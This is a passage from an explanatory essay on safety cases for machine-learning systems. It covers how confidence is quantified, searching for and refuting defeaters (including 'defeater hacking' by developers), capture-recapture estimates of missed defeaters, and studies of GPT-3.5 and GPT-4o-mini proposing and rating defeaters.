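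Oddly, adding another uncertain claim always lowers the total confidence under both methods. A careful developer who splits one vague claim into five precise ones may therefore calculate a lower figure than a careless developer who doesn't. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite Graydon and Holloway's analysis of twelve proposals for calculating confidence, all of which could produce implausible results. In their two-page summary, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby describe the available ways of assessing a case's probability as "fairly weak" and consider them useful mainly for matching effort to risk.

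Hawkins and colleagues keep their confidence arguments qualitative and leave any numbers to people who think they would be useful. That is safer for the case as a whole, because a figure that combines a measured miss rate with a guess about whether the list of cues is complete is not precise enough to report to two decimal places. Numbers are still useful within individual tests, where 186 signs or a 5-point gap has a clear meaning.

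Barrett and colleagues use such estimates more modestly, to decide what to investigate first. They would start with doubts about reasoning steps, then take those that could force the largest changes, and rank the rest by likelihood, impact and effort. For the road-sign detector, the pole test would come before the label audit, because failing it could mean retraining the model and repeating much of the other work.

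### When has the search gone far enough?

Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility the "stopping condition" for a safety case, meaning that the developer may stop when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Nobody can show that no such doubt remains about shortcuts, because the number of possible cues is unlimited. The 2024 report on defeaters leaves systematic methods of searching for them to a separate document.

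Hawkins and colleagues offer a more practical rule, that the effort spent on a gap should reflect its risk. That risk depends on how likely contrary evidence is and how much of the argument would fail if it appeared. The rule works for an identified gap, such as a lack of testing in rain at night, but it gives no guidance on how long to keep looking for gaps.

Most advice therefore concerns who should look for safety problems. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, advises developers to look for ways the system may be unsafe, to counter their tendency to seek confirmation. Barrett and colleagues want the challengers to include outsiders. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch. One of the people who challenged that safety case attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset, since they weren't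 trying to confirm that the system was safe.

Two separate groups can also provide a rough estimate of how many defeaters both have missed. If one group finds 20 serious defeaters, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the usual capture-recapture estimate is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 serious defeaters. The groups have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that the groups search independently and that every defeater is equally easy to find. Two groups of vision engineers might both think of rain and overlook road markings, and their agreement would make the search look more complete than it was.

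### Easy defeaters

Some theorists think a long list of refuted defeaters should be reassuring. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes an approach in which confidence is the absence of doubt and increases as the developer eliminates doubts. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it to what it was before anyone raised the objection.

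If refuting objections, or "defeaters", raises confidence in a safety case, a developer has an incentive to invent weak ones to refute. Gohar and colleagues call the strategic choice, omission or misclassification of defeaters "defeater hacking". They also found that several defeaters in the literature were too vague to be useful and amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work".

Part of the answer is that removing a doubt cannot raise confidence by more than the doubt had lowered it. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that the detector relies on the pole. The test described earlier, whose result favoured a sound detector by 90 to 1, would reduce that chance to about 0.12%, a gain of almost ten percentage points. If they saw only a 0.1% chance that the detector relied on the colour of passing cars, even a perfect test could add no more than 0.1 points. Refuting fifty such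 doubts would add at most five points, about half the gain from the pole test.

This reasoning only works if the reviewers judge the probabilities honestly and before they see the results. A developer can still leave out the hardest defeater, and no scoring rule will reveal the omission. Outside reviewers should therefore be able to add defeaters that the developer cannot delete, and to see which ones the developer has dismissed and why.

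### Language models as reviewers

Language models can propose defeaters quickly, and they have no stake in the product. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) reports an early test of GPT-3.5 on claims from two safety cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a small drone's battery. Human analysts had already identified 123 defeaters for these claims. The model received one claim at a time, with no examples and no description of the system.

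The model fully matched more than half of the known defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17 (14%). For the drone, it also proposed five plausible defeaters that the analysts had not listed. One was that the drone might use extra power dodging repeated interference. The model gave the example of attacks by birds, which drone operators do encounter.

The defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed matter more here than its average performance. It had trouble with those that challenged an unstated assumption. One claim about the collider depended on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but GPT-3.5 did not produce that defeater. Doubts about shortcuts are similar, since they challenge the unstated assumption that a detector with good scores relies on the sign.

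GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how many defeaters a current model would miss. The researchers measured how many known defeaters the model found, but not what share of its suggestions were worth an engineer's time. They noted that some suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as problems with the budget. Because they used a list of defeaters written by human analysts, they also could not measure how well the model finds defeaters that those analysts overlooked.

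When a model estimates how likely a defeater is to be true, repeating the question may not reveal its mistakes. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini estimate the probabilities of eight defeaters in a case about cyberattacks, and repeated the process ten times. Seven of the averages fell between 62% and 73%, and they varied by only 4 to 7 points from run to run. The procedure is repeatable, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake, just as two detectors can rely on the same white line.
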